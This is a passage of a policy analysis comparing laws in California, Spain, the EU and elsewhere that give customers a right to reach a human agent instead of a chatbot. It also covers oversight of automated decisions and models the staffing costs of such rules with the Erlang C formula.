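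Green's survey covers governments, but he sees a similar problem at technology companies. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he says the people who review Gmail account bans are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through, and may not be good at evaluating such decisions anyway. A bank's reviewers could have the same trouble with frozen accounts.

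Reviewers can fail by approving wrong decisions or, like Huq's probation officers, by overturning right ones. So we can't learn much from the share of decisions they overturn. If they overturn 2%, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading the files. A company could test the reviewers by adding some decisions known to be wrong and some known to be right to their queue, and counting how many they judge correctly.

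Powerless reviewers may also take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

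The idea also fits a call-centre agent who has to defend a freeze that software imposed, though call centres aren't among her examples. The customer hears the agent's name, shouts at them and leaves a one-star rating. If the bank counts that rating against the agent, the agent suffers for the freeze even though nobody has answered for it.

### Letting the AI agent pay

Companies could instead give the AI agent authority to issue refunds and correct records, and keep people for appeals. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) criticises the impulse to require a human in the loop whenever the stakes are high, given the evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. Her argument is about automation in general, so it doesn't show how well AI agents would handle refunds.

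There is still a good case for testing chatbots that can pay small, plausible claims on the customer's word. With that authority, Alibaba's AI agent might have refunded the missing service fee in seconds. Some customers would learn to tell it plausible lies, but low limits per claim and per account would contain the loss.

Supporters of automated decisions also say that machines are more consistent than people. Tasioulas discusses a study of American asylum cases, which found that one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although the judges received their cases at random. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that an algorithm would give the same answer on a Monday as on a Wednesday. That is true of a fixed formula, but the τ-bench tests showed that AI agents are often inconsistent.

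| Who handles the dispute | Being heard | Discretion | Answering for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agent with a script | Yes, if the agent listens | No | No |
| Human agent who can refund up to a limit | Yes, if the agent listens | Up to the limit | Yes, for decisions within the limit |
| AI agent that can refund up to a limit | Partly | Up to the limit | Only by the company as a whole |
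| The same AI agent, with appeals to a person | Yes, on appeal | Yes, if the reviewer can change the result | Yes, if the reviewer takes responsibility |

When a parcel is late, an AI agent that can issue refunds up to a limit is probably better than a human agent who can only follow a script. The AI agent can refund the money, which the customer cares about most, and the company remains legally responsible for the agent's mistakes. Being heard and having a particular person answer for the decision matter more when the sum is large, the facts are disputed or the customer needs an exception.

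An appeal provides those benefits only if the reviewer has the evidence, enough time and the power to overturn the decision. The reviewer should also send the customer a signed letter giving the actual reason for the decision. If no one at the company is willing to sign, the company should probably reconsider.

Some customers won't appeal even when a refusal is wrong. Greg, who gave up on his pension provider's phone menu, is unlikely to contest one. A company should therefore also have reviewers check a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, which can uncover mistakes affecting these customers. This is close to the audits Huq favours.

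The customer with the frozen account needs both speed and judgement. Where the law allows it, an AI agent could immediately release enough money for food and collect the customer's documents. A fraud specialist with the power to lift the freeze could then decide, before the rent is due, whether to release the rest.

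## What do the laws now require?

Spain's new law will require large companies to answer most requests for a person within about three minutes. California's will require them to make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to book an appointment. The EU right covers only financial services sold at a distance, and the United States has no federal right. None of these laws guarantees that the person who answers can change a decision. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply with Spain's law, and California's takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how well either works.

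The table compares California's AB 1609, Spain's Law 10/2025 and the EU's Directive 2023/2673.

| | California | Spain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses with over $500 million in yearly US revenue | Utilities, passenger transport and postal companies of any size, and other large consumer companies | Companies selling financial services to consumers at a distance |
| Trigger | The customer asks for a human agent | The customer asks, at any point in a call or chat | The customer asks while dealing with an online tool, before signing or, in justified cases, afterwards |
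| Time limit | Good-faith effort: 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | 95% of requests answered "on average" within three minutes | None |
| Who enforces | Public prosecutors | Consumer authorities | Authorities chosen by each country |
| Main exemptions | Hospitals, credit reporting companies, some phone and water services | Banks and phone companies follow their own rules | Services with their own EU rules on explaining contracts |

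### What a customer in California can ask for

The governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. The act sets no start date and lawmakers didn't pass it as an urgent measure, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Companies must offer a simple way to ask for a human agent on every platform where they provide customer service, including phone menus and chatbots. Customers can use ordinary commands, menu choices or spoken requests, so typing "representative" should work the first time. The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to a human agent within 15 minutes or to give a specific time within one business day when an agent will call.

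The company appears free to choose between them. If a bank has frozen an account and the customer asks for a person at 4 p.m. on Friday, with the rent due that evening, an appointment on Monday afternoon would satisfy the law.

Once an agent has answered, the company must try not to keep the customer on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time, or for more than an hour in total, including any queue for a more senior agent. This should discourage companies from answering quickly and then leaving the caller on hold or in another queue. But a company that deliberately made every caller wait 14 minutes, much as HP did with its 15-minute minimum, would still be within the limit.

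The duty applies only during the company's normal customer service hours, and it doesn't set a time limit for requests made by email, web form or voicemail. The voicemail exception could matter to callers whose phone menu ends in a voicemail box, although they could argue that they asked for a person before they reached it.

AB 1609 also forbids companies from presenting a chatbot as human, and requires them to disclose that it is a machine if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The rule is aimed at cases like Cursor's AI agent, which signed its messages "Sam". It covers only AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, so it probably doesn't apply to a scripted, button-based chatbot. Customers have the right to ask for a person with either kind of chatbot.

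### Who falls outside California's law

AB 1609 defines a "customer" as someone who lives in California, judged by their account address. It's unclear whether this covers people without an account, such as someone who gets a collection notice for a debt they don't owe, or a daughter trying to close her dead father's contract. The act elsewhere mentions service to "prospective" customers, who often have no account either, so a court might read the definition broadly.

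The act also excludes free services. This exclusion covers "services or parts of services" that offer a free option with the chance to pay later. A music company could argue that its whole service is exempt because it has a free version, while a paying subscriber could argue that only the free part is. The subscriber's reading seems more natural because the act defines services as things people pay for, but the text is ambiguous.

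Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about care, appointments, billing or insurance, which are most of the reasons people call them. Credit reporting companies are entirely exempt, which is awkward because unhappy customers can't leave them. This law would not help the customer who spent two weeks trying to reach someone about a credit report while a refinancing stalled.

Phone and water services are exempt if they follow certain service rules set by the state's utilities commission. Banks and insurers have no such exemption, although both industries opposed the bill.

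### How binding is fifteen minutes?

A company meets the good-faith requirement by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards that are designed and intended to achieve compliance". The 15 minutes is therefore closer to a planning target than a guarantee. A company that staffs for a normal Monday and falls behind on an unusually busy one has probably complied, while one that plans for 40-minute queues to save money probably hasn't. A prosecutor would need to see staffing plans and forecasts, as well as waiting times, to tell the two apart.

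The act separately excuses failures caused by unforeseen circumstances beyond the company's reasonable control, and by emergencies such as power cuts and computer outages. An airline's customers are most likely to need a person during a computer outage, but any airline would find it hard to meet a 15-minute limit that day.

The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. AB 1609 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the total could vary widely. Suppose a company with $500 million in yearly revenue never hires enough agents, and 1,000 customers wait for hours. If each customer counts as a violation, the maximum penalty is $9,995,000, or about 2% of that revenue. If the understaffing counts as one violation, the maximum is $5,000, or 0.001%.

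Only public prosecutors can bring a case under the act, so customers can't sue under it. A customer left on hold can complain to a prosecutor but can't make the prosecutor bring a case, and no penalty would compensate the customer. Prosecutors are more likely to pursue a company that ignores thousands of requests than one that fails a single customer badly.

The enacted text does not give the state's attorney general power to write regulations, contrary to a summary on the legislative tracking site GovBuddy. The meaning of "good faith" and "violation" will therefore probably depend on what prosecutors argue and judges accept.

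### Who wanted the bill, and how it changed

Assembly member Rick Chavez Zbur wrote AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act. Its sponsor (in California, the organisation that promotes a bill) was District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call-centre workers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed ten supporters in June 2026, nine of them labour organisations. The tenth was TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology's effects on workers and tenants.

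The 22 listed opponents included the state's Chamber of Commerce and associations of banks, insurers, travel companies and technology companies. Internet Works, a group of online businesses, objected that one set of rules wouldn't fit every service and that compliance would be costly. It also argued that secure online tools can be safer than the phone when customers have to prove their identity or share documents.

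AB 1609's list of supporters is consistent with a bill that protects jobs as well as customers. The unions told the committee that companies use chatbots to replace qualified agents, and that customers spend hours away from work over simple problems. Both claims can be true, but a union has a reason to prefer a rule that requires companies to have staff over one that requires them to solve customers' problems. The bill doesn't set a standard for how many problems a company must solve.

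Lawmakers loosened the bill as it moved through the legislature. The April version would have required companies to estimate the wait for a person, but the June version did not. Experiments by Kagan and colleagues suggest, however, that such estimates can help customers choose between using a bot and waiting for a person.

More changes came between June and September:

- In June, the way to ask for a person had to be "simple, clear, and conspicuous". The final act requires only "simple", and accepts any commonly understood command or menu choice.
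- Pharmacies covered by the state's rules on advising patients can now comply by returning a call within one business hour.
- The exemption for water services and the explicit excuse for emergencies are in the final act but not in the committee's June summary.
- The June version excused companies that had no phone service on 1 January 2026 from starting one. The final act moved that date to 1 January 2027.

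The last change may have the largest effect, though it looks technical. The new date was still three months away when the governor signed the act, so a company could close its phone line in December 2026 and have no duty to reopen it, as long as customers can promptly reach a human agent some other way. A text chat with a person would be a poor substitute for Greg, the pensioner who could only use the phone.

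The Assembly first passed the bill by 56 votes to 16, then accepted the Senate's amendments on 31 August by 58 to 18.

### When the bot has to fail first

California had already passed a narrower law for food delivery. AB 578, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires delivery apps to put customers through to a person when the automated system can't resolve their problem. It also entitles customers to a full refund, including fees and tips, if their order never arrives or they receive the wrong one.

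Under AB 1609, a customer can reach a human by asking for one, whereas under AB 578 the bot must first fail to resolve the problem. The AB 578 approach saves the company staff time, but it raises the question of who decides whether the bot has failed. For example, a food delivery app might count a £5 credit for a missing £30 dinner as a resolution when the customer would not.

The refund rule partly makes up for this. Someone whose dinner never arrived is legally entitled to a refund, whether a bot or a person handles the request. For a problem this simple, that clear entitlement is probably more useful than talking to a person.

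### What Spain adds to an older right

Before Law 10/2025, Spanish law already required companies that offered phone or electronic customer service to provide "direct personal attention". The new law's preamble says customers still complained of having to call repeatedly and of speaking to untrained staff who contradicted one another. The law adds deadlines, audits and a more precise definition of personal attention.

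Article 8 bans companies from using automated answering as the only form of customer service. Customers who call or contact a company electronically can ask for a person at any point, and the option must be in the main menu. The person has to identify themselves at the start and reply in real time, so a support ticket that a specialist answers the next day doesn't count.

Customers who are unhappy with the first person who helps them can ask for a supervisor or a quality department during the same call or chat. If the company can't make the transfer within three minutes, it may contact the customer later the same working day. The company can't end a call because the customer has waited too long.

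Unlike California, Spain requires companies to offer a phone service. People aged 65 or over and disabled people get priority on it, and deaf customers can choose an alternative such as instant messaging or video interpretation in sign language. The law also presumes that customers are vulnerable if they tell the company so, without their having to prove it. But they still have to tell the company, and the FCA found that most vulnerable customers in Britain don't.

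### What "95%, on average" could mean

The law requires that 95% of requests for a person be answered, "on average", in less than three minutes. The phrase "on average" makes this target hard to interpret.

On the stricter reading, at least 95 of every 100 customers must each wait less than three minutes. On the looser one, the company can exclude the longest 5% of waits and only has to keep the average of the rest below three minutes.

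Suppose 100 customers ask for a person. Sixty wait one minute, 35 wait six minutes and five wait 40 minutes. Only 60% got an answer in time, so the company fails on the stricter reading. But the 95 fastest waits add up to 270 minutes, an average of about 2 minutes 50 seconds, so the company passes on the looser one.

Lawmakers seem more likely to have meant the stricter reading, because call centres commonly set targets as a percentage of calls answered within a given time. "On average" would then mean that the company must reach 95% over some period. Article 8 doesn't define that period, but the law requires an annual evaluation, which suggests a year.

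Even a strict target can hide a terrible month if it is measured over a year. A company that gets 1,000 requests every month might answer 99.6% of them in time for eleven months, but only 45% in January, when a billing error overwhelms its staff. It would still meet a 95% target for the year, with 11,406 of 12,000 requests answered in time. The 550 customers who waited too long in January were probably the ones who most needed a person.

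A separate article sets the same target for initially answering the phone. A phone menu or voice bot can meet it if callers can explain why they are calling and ask for a person. A caller could therefore wait almost three minutes for the bot and almost three more for a human agent, and both would count as on time. Even combined, these waits would be much shorter than California's 15 minutes.

The government can issue regulations to clarify the law. Until it does or a court decides, a cautious company would plan for the stricter reading.

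### Beyond the waiting time

Law 10/2025 also gives companies at most 15 working days to resolve a complaint, or five days if it concerns a bill or a wrongful charge. If they refuse the customer's request, they must give precise and complete reasons that address every point the customer raised, and generic replies aren't allowed. They must also explain where the customer can take the dispute next.

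These rules come closer than the right to a phone call to what Tasioulas wanted from a decision-maker, because the company has to explain the individual decision. But they don't require a person to make that decision, and an AI agent could write the explanation. As with the bank's message about "unusual activity", a detailed explanation may not give the real reasons.

Companies that provide a continuing service, such as electricity, generally can't cut a customer off over a disputed matter while the complaint is open. This may help someone contesting a bill more than any conversation would, because it removes the threat of losing service while the company investigates.

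The requirement on opening hours could be the most expensive. Customer service must be available during the company's commercial hours, which for an online business are the hours when customers can make purchases. Most online shops take orders all night, so the law, read literally, would require them to offer customer service all night too, with a person available on request. The nurse would then be better off in Spain than in California. Shops may well ask the government for a less strict interpretation.

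### Which companies in Spain are covered

Spain's law covers water, gas, electricity, passenger transport and postal companies of any size. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers if they met any one of three thresholds in the previous year: at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in turnover, or a balance sheet above €43 million. Companies in the same group count together. The law applies wherever a company is based, as long as it sells in Spain.

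A retailer with €60 million in sales would have to comply in Spain but would be far too small for California's law to apply. Spain's lower threshold covers many more customers, but also companies with far fewer staff to work long service hours.

Banks and phone companies are the main exceptions. Law 10/2025 applies to them only where the rules for their sector leave a gap, though it also rewrote some of those rules.

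Banks must provide personal attention from an agent and can't rely only on automated answering. They only have to answer the phone as quickly as their technical and human resources allow, with no limit in minutes. Customers can't make a formal complaint by phone, and banks generally have a month to decide one. The three-minute target, the strictest deadline in the law that followed Carlos San Juan's protest about a bank, probably doesn't bind banks, because the banking rules already cover speed, if vaguely. A customer's lawyer could still argue that it applies because those rules set no specific limit.

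The rule for phone companies is weaker still. They may use automated answering but must "ultimately" provide a person, and the rule expressly gives customers no right to a supervisor. A company could probably make customers go through several steps with a bot before reaching a person.

The preamble justifies the separate treatment by the particular features of each sector. That is a fair reason for leaving bank supervision to the Bank of Spain and other financial regulators, which already do it, but a less convincing one for having no waiting-time target, because waiting on hold for a bank is much like waiting for an electricity company.

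### How Spain will check

The law puts the burden of proof on companies, so if an inspector asks about waiting times, the company must show that it complied. Each year, companies must measure their service against the law's standards and pay an accredited outside auditor to check the figures. The measurements can be wrong by no more than 5%. Companies must then publish the results and the audit on their websites. Smaller companies can do this every two years if they can justify it by the number of complaints they receive.

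California's AB 1609 doesn't require companies to record or publish how long customers wait, so a prosecutor might have to demand the data before knowing whether there is a problem.

Breaches of Spain's customer-service rules count as minor infringements unless there are aggravating factors. Under Spain's general consumer law, fines for minor infringements normally run from €150 to €10,000, although authorities can go higher when the company profited more than that from breaking the rules. A company with thousands of agents could save far more than €10,000 by understaffing its phones, so it may worry more about bad publicity from the published audits than about the fine.

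Companies have twelve months from the law's entry into force to adapt, so the deadline is 28 December 2026. The preamble mentions only six months, but this seems to be left over from an earlier draft, and the twelve-month period is in the binding part of the law.

### The EU's right to human intervention

Directive 2023/2673 gives consumers a right to human intervention when they buy financial services at a distance, for example on a website or through an app. It covers banking, credit, insurance, personal pensions, investments and payments. EU countries had to apply it through their own laws from 19 June 2026.

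The right is part of the rules on explaining contracts. Before the customer signs, the company must explain what the service is, what it costs and what could happen if the customer misses a payment. If the company does this through an online tool, such as a chatbot, the customer can ask for a person, and the company must provide one who speaks the language of the contract information. Someone buying travel insurance from an AI agent could use this right to ask a person whether the policy covers an existing heart condition.

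After the customer has signed, the right to reach a human applies only "in justified cases". The directive doesn't define these, which leaves much to national law. A customer who can't understand a renewal notice has a reasonable claim to speak to a human. The claim is less clear for a customer with a frozen account, because the problem isn't a failure to explain the contract. The directive also sets no time limit, so a call three days later might be enough.

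This right helps people understand what they are buying, but it does little for most of the disputes that make customers angry. It doesn't require the human they reach to have any power over the outcome. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, but only the serious ones it covers.

A separate Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives loan applicants further rights. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether they can repay, applicants can ask a person to explain the assessment, listen to their side and review the decision. The reviewer may still refuse the loan, but neither California nor Spain entitles a customer who asks for a human agent to such a review.

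EU consumers have no equivalent right when they buy shoes or book a hotel. A European Commission review of consumer law identified the lack of a general right to human contact as a gap, according to *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 2*, an article on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Freshfields, another law firm, says the concern is that people may struggle to use their consumer rights if they can't contact a person. Online sellers must give customers a phone number and an email address, but EU law sets no general limit on how long a person can take to answer.

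### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The proposal would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies in every member state without needing national laws.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which explains the proposal, lists new rules on dark patterns (designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make), influencer marketing, unfair personalisation, spending in games, addictive design, pricing and contracts. The list doesn't mention a right to reach a human, but it includes "horizontal measures" that it doesn't describe, so it doesn't rule out a provision on human contact. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) adds that the proposal covers AI agents acting on people's behalf.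 These are agents that work for the customer, for example by shopping for them, not chatbots that answer for a company.

A companion directive would amend the Consumer Rights Directive, which contains both the duty to give a phone number and the right to human intervention in financial services. The Commission says the amending directive is meant to reduce administrative burdens for companies while maintaining consumer protection, so it is unlikely to include an expensive new duty to staff phone lines.

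The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act could affect companies that hide how to reach a person, even without an explicit right to one. Article 10 would forbid online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, whereas the similar ban in the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms. A separate existing rule covers financial services sold at a distance.

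If a manager moves the "speak to a person" button two menus deeper to raise the containment rate, and 8,000 customers give up on refunds as a result, a regulator could argue that the design distorted their economic behaviour. The manager could reply that the button was still there and that nobody was deceived. The regulator would have an easier case if the company had promised a transfer that never happened, or had told callers that the lines were busy when they weren't.

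EU law already prohibits some ways of obstructing customers. When regulators decide whether a practice is aggressive, they must consider any onerous or disproportionate barriers the company puts in the way of customers who want to use their contractual rights. An insurer also commits an unfair practice if it systematically ignores letters about a claim to discourage the customer from pursuing it. These rules restrict obstruction but don't give customers a right to talk to someone. The Commission says it is keeping the substance of the current directive in the new act.

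Enforcement would be much tougher than in California or Spain. The Commission could investigate some infringements that affect several countries and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover, which would be €600 million on turnover of €10 billion. With fines that large, even an uncertain rule against manipulative menus might change companies' behaviour more than a precise three-minute target with a €10,000 fine.

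The European Parliament and the governments of the EU countries still have to agree on the text, and they could add a right to reach a person or weaken the protections already in the draft. The rules would start to apply a year after the final act enters into force, so they are unlikely to help any customer before 2028.

### Attempts in Washington

In August 2024 President Biden's administration launched an initiative called "Time Is Money" to stop companies from wasting customers' time. Biden complained of "doom loops" and said that people should be able to talk to a real person instead of working through menus. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) planned a rule that would let customers of financial companies reach a person by pressing a single button. In October the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone and cable companies, opened an inquiry into their customer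 service.

Neither step had created a general right to reach a human by the time Biden left office in January 2025. In June 2026, the California Senate committee's analysis still described the federal efforts as unsuccessful.

Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, proposed the Keep Call Centers in America Act in mid-2025. It would require call centres to disclose at the start where the agent is and whether the agent is an AI, and to transfer customers to an agent in the United States if they ask. It would also make companies that move call-centre jobs abroad ineligible for some federal money.

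This bill would let customers demand a transfer to an agent in the United States, while California's AB 1609 lets companies use human agents anywhere, including contractors. A customer who reaches a capable agent in Manila could demand a transfer to Ohio, even if the first agent was about to solve the problem. Supporters can reasonably want to protect American jobs, but it's hard to see how the agent's location would usually help the caller.

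Congress hadn't passed the bill by June. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Older rules in Brazil and Britain

Brazil tried a strict time limit long before AI agents existed. A 2008 decree required companies in federally regulated industries, such as banks, airlines and phone companies, to offer a human attendant in the first phone menu. A government order that year limited the wait to 60 seconds for most calls.

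Brazil replaced its old decree with one dated 5 April 2022, which took effect that October. Companies must keep customer service available at all hours through at least one channel, but they need to have people answering the phone for only eight hours a day. They have seven days to respond to a request. As more customers went online, Brazil moved away from guaranteeing access to a person within a set time, the kind of rule Spain is now moving towards.

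Britain instead regulates whether customer support works. Since July 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has required financial companies to give customers support that meets their needs, and not to put unreasonable barriers in their way. It doesn't give customers a general right to reach a person or limit how long they can be kept waiting. A bank could comply by using an excellent AI agent, but if customers like Greg can't get through its phone menu, the FCA can object even if a human agent is technically available. The drawback is that customers can't easily tell when a bank has broken the rule, as they could with a three-minute limit on waiting.

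### When the first figures will arrive

No compliance figures exist yet for the Spanish law or AB 1609, because companies don't have to comply with either yet. Spain's figures will probably come first. Companies there must have each year's documentation ready for the authorities by the end of the following March, so the first results for a full year under the law should appear in early 2028.

Those results will include waiting times, and the law also requires companies to survey customers' satisfaction and look for the causes of dissatisfaction. But companies will measure their own performance, and if they interpret "on average" differently, their figures won't be comparable. A company could report 95% when nearly everyone got through within three minutes, or when a third of the customers it counted had waited six minutes.

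In California, the first public evidence of whether companies comply may come from a lawsuit. A prosecutor who sues could obtain internal staffing plans and records of failed transfers, which would show far more about a company's motives than an audit of its waiting times. If no prosecutor sues, it could be because companies are complying or because nobody has checked.

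## What would the right cost, and could it backfire?

A large company needs only slightly more staff to answer requests for a person within three minutes instead of 15, while a small company needs proportionally far more. For both, a large rise in requests would probably cost more than a tighter time limit. The right could backfire if companies meet the limit without solving customers' problems. Italy has had similar rules for years, but the results its companies publish don't show whether the rules reduced waits or complaints.

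### What a time limit costs

In April 2026, eleven business groups asked California's lawmakers to reject AB 1609, which then gave companies five minutes to connect a customer to a person. In their letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), the groups warned that companies might have to hire several hundred or more call-centre workers. They predicted that some companies would fail because the new costs exceeded their profit margins, and that others would probably pass the costs on to consumers. By May the Chamber was warning of "significant financial strain" instead of failures. Neither letter estimated the cost for any company.

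Call centres commonly use the Erlang C formula to work out how many agents they need. Suppose 200 customers an hour ask for a person, and each request takes an agent six minutes on average. That makes 1,200 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 20 agents busy all the time, so the load, A, is 20. Exactly 20 agents wouldn't be enough, because requests arrive unevenly and agents can't save up their idle minutes for the next rush.

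If N is the number of agents, the chance that a customer has to wait at all is

C = X ÷ (S + X), where X = (A^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A).

Here N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1, and S is the sum of A^k ÷ k! for every whole number k from 0 to N − 1. The chance of waiting longer than a time limit t is

C × e^(−(N − A) × t ÷ T),

where T is the average length of a request and e is about 2.718.

With 24 agents, C is about 0.30, so about 30% of customers have to wait. For a three-minute limit, the exponent is −(24 − 20) × 3 ÷ 6, or −2, and e^(−2) is about 0.135. Multiplying 0.30 by 0.135 gives about 0.04, so about 4% of customers wait longer than three minutes and 96% get through in time. With 23 agents, only about 91% would get through in time.

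The table uses the stricter reading of Spain's target, in which companies answer 95% of calls in under three minutes. Qué!'s *El BOE obliga a atender las llamadas de atención al cliente* (2026) also reports the target this way. The table applies the same 95% to California's original five-minute target and its final 15-minute target, although the final act requires only a good-faith effort.

| Requests an hour | Time limit | Agents needed | Answered in time | Time agents are busy | Paid time per request |
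|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 minutes | 24 | 96.0% | 83% | 7.2 minutes |
| 200 | 5 minutes | 23 | 96.6% | 87% | 6.9 minutes |
| 200 | 15 minutes | 22 | 99.6% | 91% | 6.6 minutes |
| 20 | 3 minutes | 5 | 98.7% | 40% | 15 minutes |
| 20 | 5 minutes | 4 | 96.7% | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 20 | 15 minutes | 3 | 96.4% | 67% | 9 minutes |

The coalition called the five-minute limit a "nonstarter", and lawmakers raised it to 15 minutes. That concession reduces the number of agents the larger company in the table needs from 23 to 22.

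If an agent costs $30 an hour and the line is open 50 hours a week, keeping 24 agents at work costs about $1.9 million a year, or $3.60 per request. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that California's law covers, that is less than 0.4% of revenue. If the company passed the whole cost on to two million customers, each would pay about 94 cents a year. The true cost would be higher because agents also take breaks, train and fall ill, and higher still for companies that get far more requests for their size. But most large companies already employ some of these agents, so the law would add only part of the cost.

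At the large company, going from 22 agents to 24 also cuts the average wait from 1 minute 42 seconds to 27 seconds. Across 200 customers, that saves just over four hours of waiting for every two hours of extra paid work. At the small company, going from three agents to five saves customers only 51 minutes for the same two hours. A three-minute limit therefore looks like good value at the large company and poor value at the small one, at least for ordinary requests.

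This supports a size threshold, but ideally one based on the number of requests. California uses revenue, and Spain's law covers electricity suppliers of any size. A supplier with 20 requests an hour would have to pay for 15 minutes of an agent's time for each six-minute call. Sharing agents would reduce this cost. Ten such companies would need 50 agents separately, but only 24 if they used the same contractor and each agent could serve all ten companies' customers.

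### Busy hours and new callers

The Erlang C formula assumes requests arrive at a steady average rate, but real customers' requests don't. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), testimony from a free-market think tank, says routine swings in demand are one of the main reasons companies use chatbots, and objects that the bill would make them hire more agents instead. In June the California Chamber of Commerce likewise warned that companies might have to "staff for peak demand conditions at all times".

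The objection has some force. The 24 agents in the example can finish 240 requests an hour. If 300 customers ask for a person in one hour, about 60 will be waiting at the end of it, and the last will wait about 15 minutes. Keeping waits to three minutes during that hour would take 35 agents, and few people want a job with only one hour of work a day. If the rush came every day, the company would miss Spain's target, because more than a tenth of its requests would be late.

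California lawmakers largely met this objection by letting companies offer an appointment within one business day. The coalition had asked for 48 hours. With appointments, once demand had returned to 200 an hour, the 24 agents could call back the 60 waiting customers over the next hour and a half.

The formula also assumes that nobody hangs up. In practice, some callers do, which shortens the queue for everyone else, so companies can often manage with fewer agents than the formula gives. But some of the callers who hang up still have a problem, and a regulator who looks only at answered calls won't know about them.

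The biggest unknown is how many more customers would ask for a person if doing so were easy. In January, Gartner (2026) forecast that AI-related regulation would increase the volume of human-assisted service by 30% by 2028. In the example, that means 260 requests an hour, and meeting the three-minute target would take 30 agents instead of 24. That is six extra agents, compared with two for tightening the limit from 15 minutes to three. The two costs are also connected, because a short wait attracts people who would have used the bot if they had expected a long queue.

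Gartner's figure is a guess about the future, and many of the extra requests would be worth answering. In the earlier example, making the hidden button easy to find sent 10,000 more customers to human agents and solved the problems of 7,000 more customers. At $3.60 a request, each extra problem solved costs about $5.

Gartner also predicts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved problem by 2030, which is more than many human agents abroad cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive and AI vendors to stop subsidising their prices. AI prices are hard to predict that far ahead, but if Gartner is right, companies would save less by keeping customers from reaching human agents. California's law allows human agents to work in other countries, so complying may cost less than its opponents fear and create fewer local jobs than its union sponsor hopes.

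### Would service get worse?

In its April letter, the coalition warned that agents would rush. It gave the example of a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. The company has to confirm the death and the caller's identity and legal authority, and a hurried agent might hand the money to a fraudster.

AB 1609 limits how long customers wait, not how long agents talk to them, so an agent can spend an hour with the executor without breaking it. The limit could still indirectly put pressure on agents to keep calls short. If the company in the example cut its average call from six minutes to five, it could meet the three-minute target with 20 agents instead of 24. But if one customer in five then had to call again, there would be 240 five-minute calls, as much work as before. Companies are tempted to shorten calls even without a law, because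 shorter calls look cheaper.

In a May letter, the coalition argued that time limits are unnecessary because companies have "no incentive to extend hold times beyond what is necessary". HP's 15-minute minimum wait is a counterexample. The coalition also asked lawmakers to leave out prospective customers because they can go to a competitor, whereas existing customers can get support only from "a single source". That is a good argument for the right, since someone disputing a bill can get help only from the company that issued it.

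Internet Works, the group of online businesses, also objected that the bill would impose identical rules on free apps, paid subscriptions, business tools and online marketplaces, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Part of this complaint was out of date, because the bill already excluded free services and many business lines by then, but the rest is fair. A 15-minute limit is needlessly strict for a question about a streaming subscription and may be too slow for a customer calling while a thief is emptying their bank account. Companies can partly fix this by answering fraud calls at once and offering appointments for routine ones.

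Internet Works also feared that giving a chatbot to even a few users would trigger a duty to offer everyone a human agent, and that companies would therefore go back to static help pages and forums. The final act removes that incentive because it applies to large companies whether or not they use a chatbot. The Chamber's coalition had opposed this wider scope.

In Europe, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) made a broader case, arguing that requiring human involvement in all chatbot interactions would ignore how good automated tools are becoming. It wants the EU to enforce its existing laws instead. But the rights to human intervention that it lists cover financial services and significant automated decisions, so better enforcement wouldn't help someone whose shoes never arrived. It also says many businesses already offer a person on request. A legal requirement shouldn't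 cost those businesses much.

California's opponents won many of their more technical requests. The table compares some of these with AB 1609's final text.

| What the coalition asked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Don't make companies without a phone service start one | Met, if customers can promptly reach a person another way |
| Judge where customers live by their account address | Met |
| Name computer outages and power cuts as valid excuses | Met |
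| Remove the attorney general's power to write regulations | Met |
| Fine companies $2,500 for a first violation, after a warning, and $5,000 for later ones | Not met; the maximums are $5,000 and $10,000, with no warning |
| Leave out prospective customers | Not met |
| Require a person only after the chatbot has failed | Not met |
| Remove the words "designed and intended" from the good-faith test | Not met |

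The last request matters because, without its wording, a company might have defended long waits by showing that its staffing was commercially reasonable. The wording also requires the company to have been trying to meet the limit.

The Reason Foundation warned that, without records of waiting times, the attorney general would have to prove repeated violations from complaints alone. Earlier versions of AB 1609 required companies to run a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach a person, but lawmakers dropped that requirement.

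### How to comply without helping anyone

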